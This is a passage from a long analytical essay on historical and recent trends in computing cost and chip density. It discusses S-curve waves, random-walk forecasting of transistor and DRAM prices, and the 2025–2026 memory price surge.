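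*What Next?*, the 1999 paper whose doubling times appeared earlier, also divided the century into three growth curves, but it placed the first change at the arrival of transistors, about ten years after Nordhaus's break. There is strong evidence that growth was faster after the war than before it, but much weaker evidence for a precise number of breaks or for a smooth curve through all of them.

### The dispute between Tuomi and Kurzweil

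Ilkka Tuomi objected that the growth in chips had never been regular. He pointed to the uneven doubling times of Intel's processors, and he also criticised how supporters of Moore's law chose their evidence.

By 1975 Moore had switched from counting components on the most economical chips to counting them on the most complex chips anyone could make. In a chart published in 1979, he called this maximum the "Moore's Law limit", and most of the Intel chips on the chart had between a tenth and a thousandth that many components. Under the new definition, an ordinary chip that fell far short of the trend was no longer evidence against it.

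Tuomi also questioned Moore's 1975 breakdown of the sources of growth, which assumed a chip with about 64,000 components. The newest device on Moore's chart stored 16,384 bits, and Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components. Using 32,000 would have reduced the contribution of clever design from 100-fold to 50-fold, but the growth since 1959 only from 16 doublings to 15. The error therefore matters more for Moore's explanation of the growth than for the trend.

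Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, two computers he knew first-hand "never really existed": a quarter-MIPS machine he had used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars, and a 1,000-MIPS machine he had recently bought for $2,000.

If the first computer cost $3 million, performance per dollar rose about six million-fold in roughly 35 years, before adjusting for inflation. That is 22.5 doublings, or one every 19 months. But comparing two machines gives only an average rate, and Tuomi had not denied that computers improved enormously.

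Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concluded that Tuomi and Kurzweil were using the word "exponential" differently. Tuomi meant it in the strict sense, while Kurzweil used it very loosely and took Tuomi to be claiming that progress was linear. They were closer on the strict question than their exchange suggests, because Kurzweil, who proposed a double exponential, also rejected a constant doubling time, though for the opposite reason, since he thought progress was speeding up.

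### Trends that were not exponential

Muehlhauser and Rieber also checked Kurzweil's broader claim that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially. Several did not:

- Processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Kurzweil's 2005 book had projected them to 2016 from an industry roadmap of 2002, and the actual speeds fell far short.
- The capacity of DRAM chips quadrupled every three years for two decades. From 1998 it only doubled every two years, and from 2006 to 2010 it doubled just once. Capacity per dollar slowed as well.
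- The cost of SRAM, a faster type of memory, dropped steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards.
- The cost of hard-disk storage fell exponentially for about 30 years. Then floods in Thailand damaged factories in October 2011, prices rose, and they were still comparatively flat when the review appeared.

Computations per dollar, by contrast, still looked exponential. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's series with newer processors and saw no break in the trend. Their series is the most direct continuation of the data behind the superexponential result, but they only plotted the points and did not re-estimate λ.

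These examples don't refute the results for the six series, which measure the best available way to do a whole task. A computer can get better value from several processor cores when clock speeds stall. But the examples show that "information technology" is too broad a category to have a single growth law, and that growth in one component can slow or stop even after 20 or 30 regular years.

### The record after 2005

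The long datasets end around the time Dennard scaling failed and chip progress began to change, so they contain little evidence about the years since. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends Nordhaus's approach to 2022. It matches the benchmark scores of central processors (CPUs) with their prices, and uses separate data for graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many calculations in parallel.

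The listed rates are easy to misread because they use base-10 logarithms. A decline of 19.5% a year means that the logarithm of cost falls by 0.195 a year, so cost falls by 36%. Dividing 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, by each rate gives the halving times below.

| Cost of computation | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, average of four benchmarks | 1.5 years | 3.3 years | 21 years |
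| GPUs | no data | 2.1 years (from 2006) | 3.7 years |
| CPUs and GPUs, weighted by their use in supercomputers | 1.6 years | 3.0 years | 5.1 years |
| CPUs and GPUs, assuming fast adoption of GPUs | 1.5 years | 3.3 years | 3.6 years |

The 21-year figure exaggerates the slowdown. The cost rose after 2015 on one of the four benchmarks, which measures single tasks with fractional numbers. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for this kind of computing, including from AI, may have pushed prices up. Without that benchmark, the halving time is about eight years. The combined figures are also uncertain, because nobody knows what share of the world's computing was done on GPUs in each year.

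The date of the slowdown is less clear than Coyle and Hampton's summary suggests. They say that the decline in cost slowed from the mid-2010s "but not earlier", while the peer-reviewed version, *21st century progress in computing*, dates the change to 2010. Yet their estimates show a statistically significant slowdown after 2005 on three of the four CPU benchmarks. If GPUs spread quickly, almost all of the slowdown came after 2005 and very little after 2015. Coyle and Hampton also chose 2005 and 2015 as breakpoints in advance, so their method could not identify a different year.

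Every row nevertheless supports the same conclusion. Doubling times grew, whereas any curve with λ below zero requires them to keep shrinking. The new data are not strictly comparable with Nordhaus's, because they cover chips rather than whole computers and rely largely on servers. But the two sources give similar values where they overlap (1.1 and 1.5 years), so the change of method is unlikely to explain a later rise to more than three years. Even the 1.7-year doubling time that Epoch AI measured for AI chips is longer than Nordhaus's figure for the 1990s.

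The forum post *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* defends the opposite view. It adds one recent graphics card, the AMD RX 7600, to Kurzweil's chart of the twentieth century and finds that the trend continued "essentially unabated" to 2023. It therefore rejects doubling times of two to three years as a guide to the future.

One more data point can show that the total improvement since 1900 is still close to the old curve, but it provides very little evidence about the rate over the last 15 years, because even a tenfold shortfall is hard to see on a logarithmic chart that covers more than a century. A graphics card also reaches its peak speed only on work that it can split into many parallel pieces, so plotting it on the same line as general-purpose computers overstates the recent trend.

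The slowdown after 2005 adds to the evidence from Nagy and colleagues that the growth rate has not been constant. But the doubling time has not kept shrinking, so neither the power function nor the double exponential describes the years to 2022. A two-piece exponential would now need at least a third piece, which is the kind of failure they warned about.

### From a century of technologies to one decade

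Many writers use the long record to argue that progress will continue even if a particular technology stalls. The investor Steve Jurvetson makes this case in *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023). He accepts that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, but says that computation as a whole "tends to follow a pure exponential" as one technology replaces another. He adds that the Depression and the world wars did not meaningfully change the trend.

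That description conflicts with the statistical evidence. Nagy and colleagues rejected a pure exponential in all six series, and Nordhaus found the largest break in the record during the Second World War. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because engineers have repeatedly found a better way to compute and the cost of computing has fallen over every period Nordhaus compared.

The weaker version is little help in forecasting the next ten years. Nordhaus's data imply an average continuous rate of 19% a year from 1850 to 2006, but no period in his table has a rate close to that. The rates are far lower in every comparison before World War II and higher in every one after it. Ten years at the slowest postwar rate would bring an 18-fold improvement, compared with almost 1,700-fold at the fastest. In 1980, a forecaster with only the full historical curve to go on could not have known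 which of the two to expect.

Forecasts for a single technology can go wrong even when the broader trend holds. The 20 years of DRAM data available in 1998 pointed to a 256-fold increase in chip capacity by 2010. The actual increase was about 32-fold, although computations per dollar showed no obvious break over the same period. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) also found that, across many technologies, errors grow with the length of the forecast. The recent record of silicon chips is therefore better evidence about their next decade than a curve that begins with mechanical calculators.

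The century-long record is more relevant to whether something will replace silicon, but it contains few cases. Nordhaus lists seven stages of computing, from manual calculation to the microprocessor, which gives only six transitions. A series of record-setting machines also omits failed candidates, so it cannot show how often a promising replacement failed.

New computing technologies have overlapped with the ones they replaced. In Nordhaus's data, the first transistor computers date from 1956, five years before the last vacuum-tube machines. The first microprocessors date from 1971, eight years before the last machines with earlier kinds of transistor circuit. If the next transition follows the same pattern, a technology that will take over within ten years should already be in working computers, or close to it.

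## Is the smooth trend made of separate S-shaped waves?

Computing has kept improving because engineers replaced each technology that reached its limits with a better one. The same may have happened on a smaller scale within silicon chips, with each new way of making transistors bringing its own burst of progress. If so, the steady trend is an average over separate waves, and the growth rate of the last few years mostly depends on which part of a wave they fall in.

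### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

The usual formula for an S-shaped curve is the logistic function:

y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t−τ)))

K is the ceiling, r is the continuous growth rate at the start, and τ is the midpoint, when y reaches half of K. The growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − y/K). It stays close to r while y is a small fraction of K, falls to half of r at the midpoint, and approaches zero as y nears K.

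The table compares an exponential that doubles every two years with two logistic curves that start at the same size and with almost the same growth rate.

| Years | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 14 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

After 10 years, the curve with the lower ceiling is only 3% below the exponential. The shortfall equals the share of the ceiling that the curve has reached, so it is 10% at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% at half. Chip data rarely follow a trend that closely, since dating a chip differently can change its expected value by more than a factor of two. A forecaster may therefore not notice the bend until the curve reaches about half its ceiling, when only one more doubling remains.

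*Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies through patent social network* (2023), which fits logistic curves to patent counts, warns that estimates of the ceiling, K, can be unstable for technologies with a short history. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) projects the number of particle accelerators to 2050 with four curves, each with a different assumed ceiling, instead of estimating the ceiling. In a test on data outside the fit, the logistic model had only a small advantage over an exponential, with an average error of 12% against 16%.

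Forecasts of AI progress have the same problem. METR measured the time horizons of leading AI models and found exponential growth. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fitted a logistic curve to these horizons and found a midpoint in June 2025, which implies a ceiling of about twice the level at that date. The paper measured errors on an ordinary scale rather than a logarithmic one, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, largely determined the result. It also stressed that data alone could not rule out either curve.

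Later models passed that ceiling. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. That is more than three times its estimate of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fits a series of logistic waves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems. Its data end in 2023, and it puts the fastest point of the current wave at about 2024. A logistic curve grows fastest at its midpoint, where it has reached half its ceiling. When the curve is fitted to something that is still growing, the midpoint will often fall near the end of the data, because a much earlier midpoint would contradict the recent growth, and a curve with a much later one would be hard to tell from an exponential. Even a slight slowdown in the latest points can therefore produce a ceiling at about twice the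 current level.

### How waves can add up to an exponential

Denning and Lewis (2017), in *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth*, attribute the long growth of computing to "technology jumping", in which companies improve one technology while it is growing quickly, then switch to another as the first nears the midpoint of its S-shaped curve. One of their examples is the switch to chips with several processor cores. They argue that growth has to continue at three levels: in chips, in complete computers (which also need faster memory and connections) and in the number of people who adopt them, since sales pay for the next generation. They expected growth to continue for decades.

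Other technologies have followed a similar pattern. According to *Big and Small* (2010), the beam energy of each type of particle accelerator grew exponentially until it reached a ceiling. The highest energy across all types still grew exponentially, increasing 10-billion-fold in 60 years. *The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016) attributes about 25 years of near-annual doubling in the storage density of hard disks to five successive technologies.

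However, successive S-curves add up to a constant exponential growth rate only if each wave raises the ceiling by a similar factor and the waves arrive at regular intervals. Suppose each wave has a ceiling ten times as high as the last and a new wave arrives every 6.6 years. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so the average doubling time is two years. If the waves came ten years apart, it would be three years. If each wave raised the ceiling by the same amount instead of the same factor, growth would be linear.

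Denning and Lewis explain why companies look for a new technology when an old one slows down, but not why they would find one in time. For example, companies found no way to keep processor clock speeds growing.

Waves can also multiply rather than add, as when finer lines and better circuit layouts both raise the number of components on a chip. Ge and colleagues analysed a product of logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. The curves' growth rates add up, so the product grows fastest while all of them are growing. Its growth slows each time a curve passes its midpoint, and the product levels off after the last curve does.

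The slowdown that Moore forecast in 1975 was one such step, because only one of his three sources of growth was running out. Growth can continue at a constant rate only if new sources of improvement appear as quickly as old ones run out.

### Six waves in Fairchild and Intel chips

In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) looked for S-shaped waves in the density of chips made between 1959 and 2013. They used early integrated circuits from Fairchild and later processors from Intel, and kept only the densest chip of each year.

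They studied density to leave out growth that came only from larger chips. Intel's 80386 processor of 1985, for example, had twice as many transistors as its 80286 of 1982 but was no denser.

In Burg and Ausubel's data, the number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, close to Moore's figures. Chip area doubled every 8.3 years, or 100 months. Density is the transistor count divided by the area, so in the later period it should have doubled every 33 months (1/25 − 1/100 = 3/100 of a doubling per month). Their fit to the density data gave the same figure for the years from 1973, and 17 months for the years before.

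This stepwise exponential, with one constant growth rate followed by another, did not fit well. Long runs of consecutive points fell on the same side of the line, and every point from 1999 onwards was well above it. Burg and Ausubel then fitted sums of logistic waves and compared the models using the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), which serves the same purpose as the BIC and gives better models lower scores.

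| Model | Result | AICc |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise exponential | Doubling every 17 months, then every 33 | −26 |
| Two logistic waves | Midpoints in 1979 and 2008 | −40 |
| Six logistic waves | Midpoints from 1966 to 2008 | −46 |

Halving the difference in AICc between two models and raising e to that power gives their relative support. By this measure, two waves have about 1,100 times as much support as the stepwise exponential, and six waves have about 20 times as much as two.

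| Midpoint of wave | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling (transistors per mm²) | Increase over previous ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 6.1 | 18 | |
| 1972 | 5.5 | 350 | 19-fold |
| 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 | 8-fold |
| 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 | 11-fold |
| 1999 | 4.9 | 680,000 | 22-fold |
| 2008 | 9.5 | 10 million | 15-fold |

Burg and Ausubel's table lists a far higher figure for the last ceiling, but that figure lies well outside its stated confidence interval and is almost certainly a misprint. The interval and the two-wave fit both suggest that the correct value is 10 million.

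They summarise the pattern as density growing at least tenfold within about six years, then hardly growing for at least three years. A tenfold gain every nine years is an average doubling time of 33 months, the same as in the later stage of the exponential model. During the six fast years, density would double every 22 months.

Burg and Ausubel suggest a cause for most waves, such as the first silicon-gate transistors for the third and printing with deep ultraviolet light for the sixth. These links are loose. Engineers demonstrated deep ultraviolet printing in 1982, long before the sixth wave. For another wave, Burg and Ausubel name a product, Intel's 80486 processor, rather than a manufacturing technique. The industry introduced so many techniques that it is easy to find one near the start of any wave.

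### How chips passed the last ceiling

The final wave's ceiling should have been relatively easy to estimate, because the fitted curve had already reached about 91% of it by 2013, the last year of data. The two-wave fit gave a narrow 95% range for it of roughly 9 to 11 million transistors per square millimetre.

Intel exceeded that range within two years. It had stopped publishing transistor counts, but outside estimates for its 2015 Skylake processor imply about 14 million transistors per square millimetre.

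Current chips are far denser. NVIDIA says its Rubin processor has 336 billion transistors, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each of its two main dies at around 800 square millimetres. That is about 210 million transistors per square millimetre, 21 times the fitted ceiling. The true figure may be somewhat lower if the total includes transistors on smaller dies in the same package, but Apple's A17 phone processor had reached about 183 million per square millimetre in 2023.

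The exponential model would have done much better, despite its worse AICc score. One of Intel's densest processors of 2012 had 8.75 million transistors per square millimetre. Doubling that every 33 months gives about 300 million in 2026, roughly 1.4 times Rubin's density. This is only a rough test, because Rubin is a graphics processor made by TSMC, and a chip's density depends on its design as well as its manufacturing process.

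Burg and Ausubel wrote that another wave was due, which would take density past 10 million. They also fitted an S-curve through the midpoints of the six waves. It suggested that density would level off after one or possibly two more waves, though they called this step speculative. Past ceilings rose 14-fold on average, so a single wave of that size would have ended at about 140 million. Rubin has already passed that level, so the projection can hold only if there are two more waves or the seventh is larger than average.

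The narrow confidence interval was misleading because it was calculated as if the number of waves were correct. Data from the middle and end of a wave can show where that wave will level off. But a wave that has not started adds almost nothing to earlier measurements, so no fit to past densities can show whether another will follow.

### How strong the evidence for waves is

Each logistic wave has three parameters, so the six-wave model has 18. With one chip a year, there were at most 55 data points, or about nine per wave. AICc accounts for this with a penalty, which for 55 points is 55 with 18 parameters and about 14 with six parameters. The six-wave model therefore had to fit much more closely than a six-parameter model to score better.

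Burg and Ausubel argue that they also limited overfitting by reading the timing and length of the waves directly from the data. But choosing parameters by inspecting the same data used for the fit can cause overfitting just as easily. Their search looked for steep rises followed by at least four years of nearly flat growth, which made flat spells more likely to appear in the results.

The odds of 1,100 to 1 are also too high if errors in neighbouring years are correlated. The calculation treats each year as independent evidence, so it counts a long run of unusually dense chips many times. Burg and Ausubel did not test an exponential with three or more stages. A faster stage in the 1990s might have removed much of the misfit after 1998.

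*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) objects more generally that short stretches of a noisy exponential can look like S-curves, but that the pattern does not hold over longer periods. It also cites the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who found that the flattening of S-curves for individual components was specific to particular firms.

Christensen's finding matters here because the data come from only two companies, Fairchild and then Intel. Burg and Ausubel chose them for their long records, but Intel did not always make the densest processors. Its Pentium Pro of 1995 had about 18,000 transistors per square millimetre, while the StrongARM, which the computer maker DEC introduced around the same time, had about 50,000.

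The difference grew after the data ended. Burg and Ausubel thought unofficial figures for later Intel chips, which showed density still growing slowly, supported their model. But in 2018, when Intel still made most of its processors with a 2014 process, TSMC was making Apple's A12 phone processor with 83 million transistors per square millimetre. Phone processors are usually denser than desktop ones, but this was almost six times the density of Skylake. A forecaster who followed only Intel could have mistaken one company's delay for the end of an industry-wide wave.

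Keeping only the densest chip of each year is reasonable for measuring what factories can do, because products made with older techniques would blur the changes. But the result also depends on what Intel decided to put on its chips, and part of one apparent burst of miniaturisation came from such a decision. One version of Intel's Pentium III processor from 1999 had about 74,000 transistors per square millimetre, and the next version, called Coppermine, had about 263,000. Features shrank from 250 to 180 nanometres, which accounts for a 1.9-fold increase in density. Much of the remaining 1.8-fold increase came, as with the Celeron, from moving fast memory, which packs transistors tightly, onto the processor.

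The data are good evidence that density grew unevenly, much weaker evidence that it grew in six distinct waves, and almost no evidence that the next wave will have a similar size and length.

### Forecasting when growth is uneven

If growth comes in waves, the recent rate can be a poor guide to future growth even when the long-run average is constant. In Burg and Ausubel's typical cycle, density grows quickly for six years and then stays flat for three. Extending the fast rate for 20 years would predict a 2,150-fold increase, whereas the average over whole cycles would give about 170-fold. Extending a flat spell would predict no growth. A forecaster can more safely measure growth between matching points in the cycle, such as from the start of one flat spell to the start of the next, about nine years later.

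A flat year is only weak evidence that progress has ended. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that it has. Every year will be flat if progress has ended, but one year in three will be flat even if the waves are continuing. Seeing one flat year should raise the estimate to 25%. A second and third would add little, because flat years come in groups.

A fast year is even weaker evidence of a lasting acceleration, because two years in three are fast under the ordinary pattern. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance that growth will stay at the fast rate from now on should raise it to only about 14% after a fast year. The same caution applies to the doubling of AI chips' performance per dollar after mid-2024, and to superexponential curves fitted to data that end in a fast spell.

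Longer flat stretches are more informative. The longest in the six-wave fit lasted between four and five years in the mid-1980s, so ten flat years would be well outside the pattern. A forecaster can learn more quickly by checking other manufacturers. If density stalls at one company while its competitors keep improving, the cause is probably that company's technology or product choices. A stall at every leading manufacturer would be much stronger evidence that the current way of making chips is nearing its limits.

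## How far ahead can a steady trend be trusted?

Measuring growth over whole cycles gives a forecaster a trend line, but doesn't show how far future prices may stray from it. That depends on whether an unusually good or bad year has lasting effects. If later years cancel out those effects, even a 20-year forecast can be fairly precise. If they don't, the errors add up and the range of plausible outcomes widens with each year ahead.

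### Passing noise and lasting shocks

Let y be the natural logarithm of a price and μ, the drift, its average change per year. The drift is negative when the price falls. Fitting a straight line by ordinary regression assumes a fixed trend with passing noise:

y_t = y_0 + μt + e_t

The noise e_t affects only year t. In a random walk with drift, each year's price instead builds on the previous year's:

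y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Each shock n_t is permanent, so the price after t years reflects the sum of all the shocks up to then. Without noise, the two formulas describe the same exponential.

Suppose a shortage pushes a price to twice its trend value. If the price follows a fixed trend, the best forecast for next year is still the trend value. If it follows a random walk, forecasts start from the new price, so the shortage doubles the forecast for every later year.

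At long range, a fixed trend gives much narrower error bars than a random walk, in which each year's shock carries over into all later years. Under a fixed trend, a forecast for ten years ahead includes the noise of only the tenth year, and uncertainty about the slope adds little. With 38 years of data, the standard error of a ten-year forecast is only about 4% larger than that of a one-year forecast under a fixed trend, but 3.5 times as large under a random walk. If shocks do accumulate, a forecaster who assumes a fixed trend will be far too confident.

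In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) compared the two models on the costs of many technologies. Most of the cost records were too short for a formal test to show whether shocks last, so they judged the models by forecast accuracy. The random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are hardware (transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes).

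Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past year using only the data available then and comparing the forecast with what happened. Each forecast started from that year's cost and used the five most recent yearly changes in cost. They repeated this from every feasible year, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

To compare steady technologies with erratic ones, they divided each error by the technology's volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly changes, and squared the result. If shocks are independent, the average of this normalised squared error should be

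(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past changes used. The factor in front allows for error in estimating the volatility. It is 2 when m is 5, but only 1.06 when m is 37.

The τ term comes from future shocks. The variances of independent shocks add up, so ten years of shocks have ten times the variance of one year's. This part of the error would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

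The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. Averaging m past changes gives an estimate with 1/m the variance of a single change. Any error in the drift repeats every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its square is τ² times as large. With five past changes, the term is 80 for a 20-year forecast, compared with 20 from future shocks. With 37 past changes, it is only 11.

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, though they grew with time in much the same way. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by allowing shocks to be correlated, so that a year of fast progress tends to be followed by another. In their corrected model, each year's shock is new noise plus a fraction θ of the previous year's noise. Setting θ = 0.63 matched the errors well. Over long horizons, with plenty of past data, this correlation multiplies the expected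 squared error by about 1.9, which makes the error bars 38% wider on a logarithmic scale.

Since Farmer and Lafond chose θ to fit the errors, the model's match to the errors' overall size is not independent evidence for it. The match across 20 horizons is better evidence, because no single value of θ was guaranteed to fit them all.

For a typical technology in the sample, forecasts also improved when they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window that a reasonable number of records allowed. If growth rates had shifted often, older data would have made the forecasts worse.

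Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. The choice of technologies may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used the complete records to exclude 13 technologies that hadn't improved significantly, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out.

### Transistor and memory prices ten years ahead

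Farmer and Lafond used 37 yearly changes in transistor prices to estimate a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. This drift means the price falls by 39% in a typical year. In about two-thirds of years, the fall should be between 23% and 52%.

After ten years, the total drift is −5, so the median forecast is a price e^5 = 148 times lower. The error range, before correcting for correlated shocks, follows in three steps:

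- The variance of the forecast, in units of the squared volatility, is 10 + 100/37 = 12.7.
- The standard error is 0.24 × √12.7 = 0.86.
- A 95% range extends 2.03 standard errors either way, or 1.73. (The multiplier is slightly above the usual 1.96 because the volatility is an estimate.)

Since e^1.73 is about 5.7, the range is 148/5.7 to 148 × 5.7, or roughly 26-fold to 840-fold. The table shows the same calculation for other horizons and adds the correction with θ = 0.63.

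| Years ahead | Median fall in transistor price | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.0 to 2.7 | 1.0 to 2.7 |
| 5 | 12-fold | 3.8 to 39 | 2.7 to 56 |
| 10 | 148-fold | 26 to 840 | 14 to 1,500 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 1,500 to 330,000 | 560 to 870,000 |

The correction may be too large for transistors. Transistor data alone give a θ of only 0.19, which would put the ten-year range at about 20-fold to 1,100-fold. But Farmer and Lafond considered estimates from single technologies unreliable, and an average of 0.25 across technologies was too low to explain the forecast errors.

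A regression line would give a narrower range. If transistor prices followed a random walk with this volatility, their past movements would typically appear as a scatter of about 0.39 around the fitted line. Treating that scatter as temporary noise would give a ten-year range of roughly 60-fold to 350-fold.

The table also shows that the average rate becomes easier to predict over longer periods, even as the price becomes harder to predict. With correlated shocks, the ten-year price range corresponds to an average halving time between about 0.9 and 2.6 years. Over 20 years, the longest halving time in the range falls to 2.2 years because good and bad years partly average out. But the highest price in the 20-year range is about 1,500 times the lowest.

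DRAM has a similar drift of −0.45, but its volatility is 0.38. With 36 yearly changes, the median forecast is a 90-fold fall in price over ten years, with a 95% range of 5.7-fold to 1,400-fold. Correcting for correlated shocks widens the range to between 2.2-fold and 3,700-fold. The median is not far from that for transistors, but the corrected range includes a price that only roughly halves in ten years.

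Technologies that improve faster are usually more volatile. Farmer and Lafond's straight-line fit across technologies predicts a volatility of 0.36 for a technology improving as fast as DRAM and 0.40 for one improving as fast as transistors. DRAM's actual volatility is fairly close to the prediction, but transistor prices have been unusually steady for their rate of improvement. Applying the transistor error bars to another fast-improving technology would probably make its forecast look too certain.

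### Forecasts from time and from production

These forecasts are based only on time. Wright's law, which links cost to cumulative production, might do better because it accounts for how much manufacturers make. In a 2013 comparison of six formulas on 62 technologies, Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law forecast best, but Farmer and Lafond describe it as roughly tied with Moore's law (here, any exponential fall in cost over time). The comparison also assumed that costs follow fixed trends, without shocks that have lasting effects.

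Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, using models in which shocks accumulate. Wright's law had a large advantage because its forecasts used actual future production, which no real forecaster would know, but it did only slightly better than Moore's law. The two sets of forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

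Cumulative transistor production grew at a continuous rate of 0.582 a year, and each 1% increase went with a fall in cost of about 0.849%. Sahal's result then implies that the logarithm of cost should fall by 0.582 × 0.849 = 0.494 a year, almost the same as the 0.498 measured directly against time. The unexplained volatility was 0.226 under Wright's law and 0.240 under Moore's law. For hard disks, Wright's law did worse, at 0.364 compared with 0.314 for Moore's law.

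Adding up past production also smooths out its good and bad years. Lafond and colleagues showed that if production grows at a continuous rate g, the volatility of cumulative production is roughly the volatility of production multiplied by √tanh(g/2). At a growth rate of 10% a year, this factor is about 0.22. Cumulative production therefore follows a fairly smooth exponential even when production varies a great deal.

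For forecasting prices in a given year, Moore's law is simpler than Wright's law and nearly as accurate, because Wright's law also needs a forecast of production. Wright's law is more useful to a government or company that can choose how much to produce, provided that more production causes costs to fall. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and noted that no forecasting method is generally accepted as superior.

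### The memory-price rise of 2025–2026

DRAM prices have since tested these models severely. They rose sharply instead of falling, because demand from AI data centres exceeded supply. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while the number of bits shipped rose only about 4%. If both figures cover the same period, the average price per bit rose about 4.5-fold.

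The yearly averages from Micron, one of the three largest DRAM makers, are easier to compare with Farmer and Lafond's yearly data. Libnanews' *AMR Price* (2026) takes them from the company's annual reports, which give approximate changes. The last column below shows how far each change in the logarithm of price was from the usual fall of 0.45, divided by DRAM's volatility of 0.38.

| Micron's fiscal year | Change in average DRAM price | Change in logarithm | Surprise, in volatilities |
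|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Down by almost half | about −0.65 | −0.5 |
| 2024 | Up just over 10% | about +0.10 | +1.4 |
| 2025 | Up by a little over 40% | about +0.35 | +2.1 |
| 2026 | Up about 180% | about +1.03 | +3.9 |

With this drift and volatility, DRAM prices should rise in about one year in eight, but a surprise as large as that of 2026 should happen only once in several thousand years. Measured by the 4.5-fold rise in the industry's average price, the surprise would be 5.1 times the volatility. This exaggerates it, because the rise is between single quarters, and yearly averages smooth out peaks.

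The true odds were probably not that extreme. The estimate of one in several thousand years comes from the assumed shape of the distribution. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that large shocks were more common than this shape implies, but their sample has fewer than 1,000 yearly changes across all 53 technologies, which is too few to show how often surprises of almost four volatilities occur.

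Allowing for correlated shocks also makes the whole episode less surprising than its worst year. Over the four years to 2026, Micron's average price rose about 2.3-fold, when the forecast was a sixfold fall. After correcting for correlated shocks, the miss is 2.5 standard errors, and one that large would happen about 1% of the time. However, the comparison starts in 2022 and so includes the price slump of 2023. Starting after the slump would show a larger miss.

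The downward drift in prices may have weakened before the surge. TechRadar gives a peak of about $1 per gigabit for server memory in 2018 and says DRAM once cost 20 to 30 cents. If prices reached that level by early 2025, they had fallen only about fourfold in seven years, even measured from a peak. The average continuous rate of decline would have been 0.2 a year, less than half the 0.45 in the older record. This estimate is rough because the two prices are for somewhat different products. With a drift of −0.2, the surprise of 2026 shrinks to 3.2 volatilities.

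Micron's average price rose partly because the mix of products it sold changed, including more memory for data centres. But individual products also became much more expensive. According to TechRadar, the contract price (what large buyers negotiate) of one common 16-gigabit chip rose 5.5-fold, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

Market specialists also underestimated the rise. In October 2025 the research firm TrendForce raised its forecast for that quarter's increase in conventional DRAM contract prices from 8–13% to 18–23% (Evertiq, *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices*, 2025). Prices actually rose 45–50% (Evertiq, *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ*, 2026). For the following quarter, TrendForce first forecast a 55–60% increase and then one of 90–95% (Evertiq, *DRAMpocalypse*, 2026).

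Wright's law would not have predicted the surge either. Cumulative production rises whenever factories make anything, so the formula always predicts a lower cost, and the effect of a shortage can appear only as noise.

Memory prices rose in the shortage, but this does not mean that the technology got worse. In the last quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, Micron had a gross margin of 87%, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), so production costs took up only 13 cents of each dollar of sales. The rise in prices is largely irrelevant to a forecast of manufacturing progress, but it cancels several years of progress in a forecast of how much memory a given budget will buy.

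### Whether the shock will last

If prices follow a fixed trend, the best forecast is that they will quickly return to the old line, whereas under a random walk they start falling from the new level. With the old drift of −0.45, the random walk's median forecast is that prices will take four to five years to fall from $1.90 per gigabit, the average in the third quarter of 2026, back to 20 or 30 cents. With a drift of −0.2, the same fall takes about nine to eleven years.

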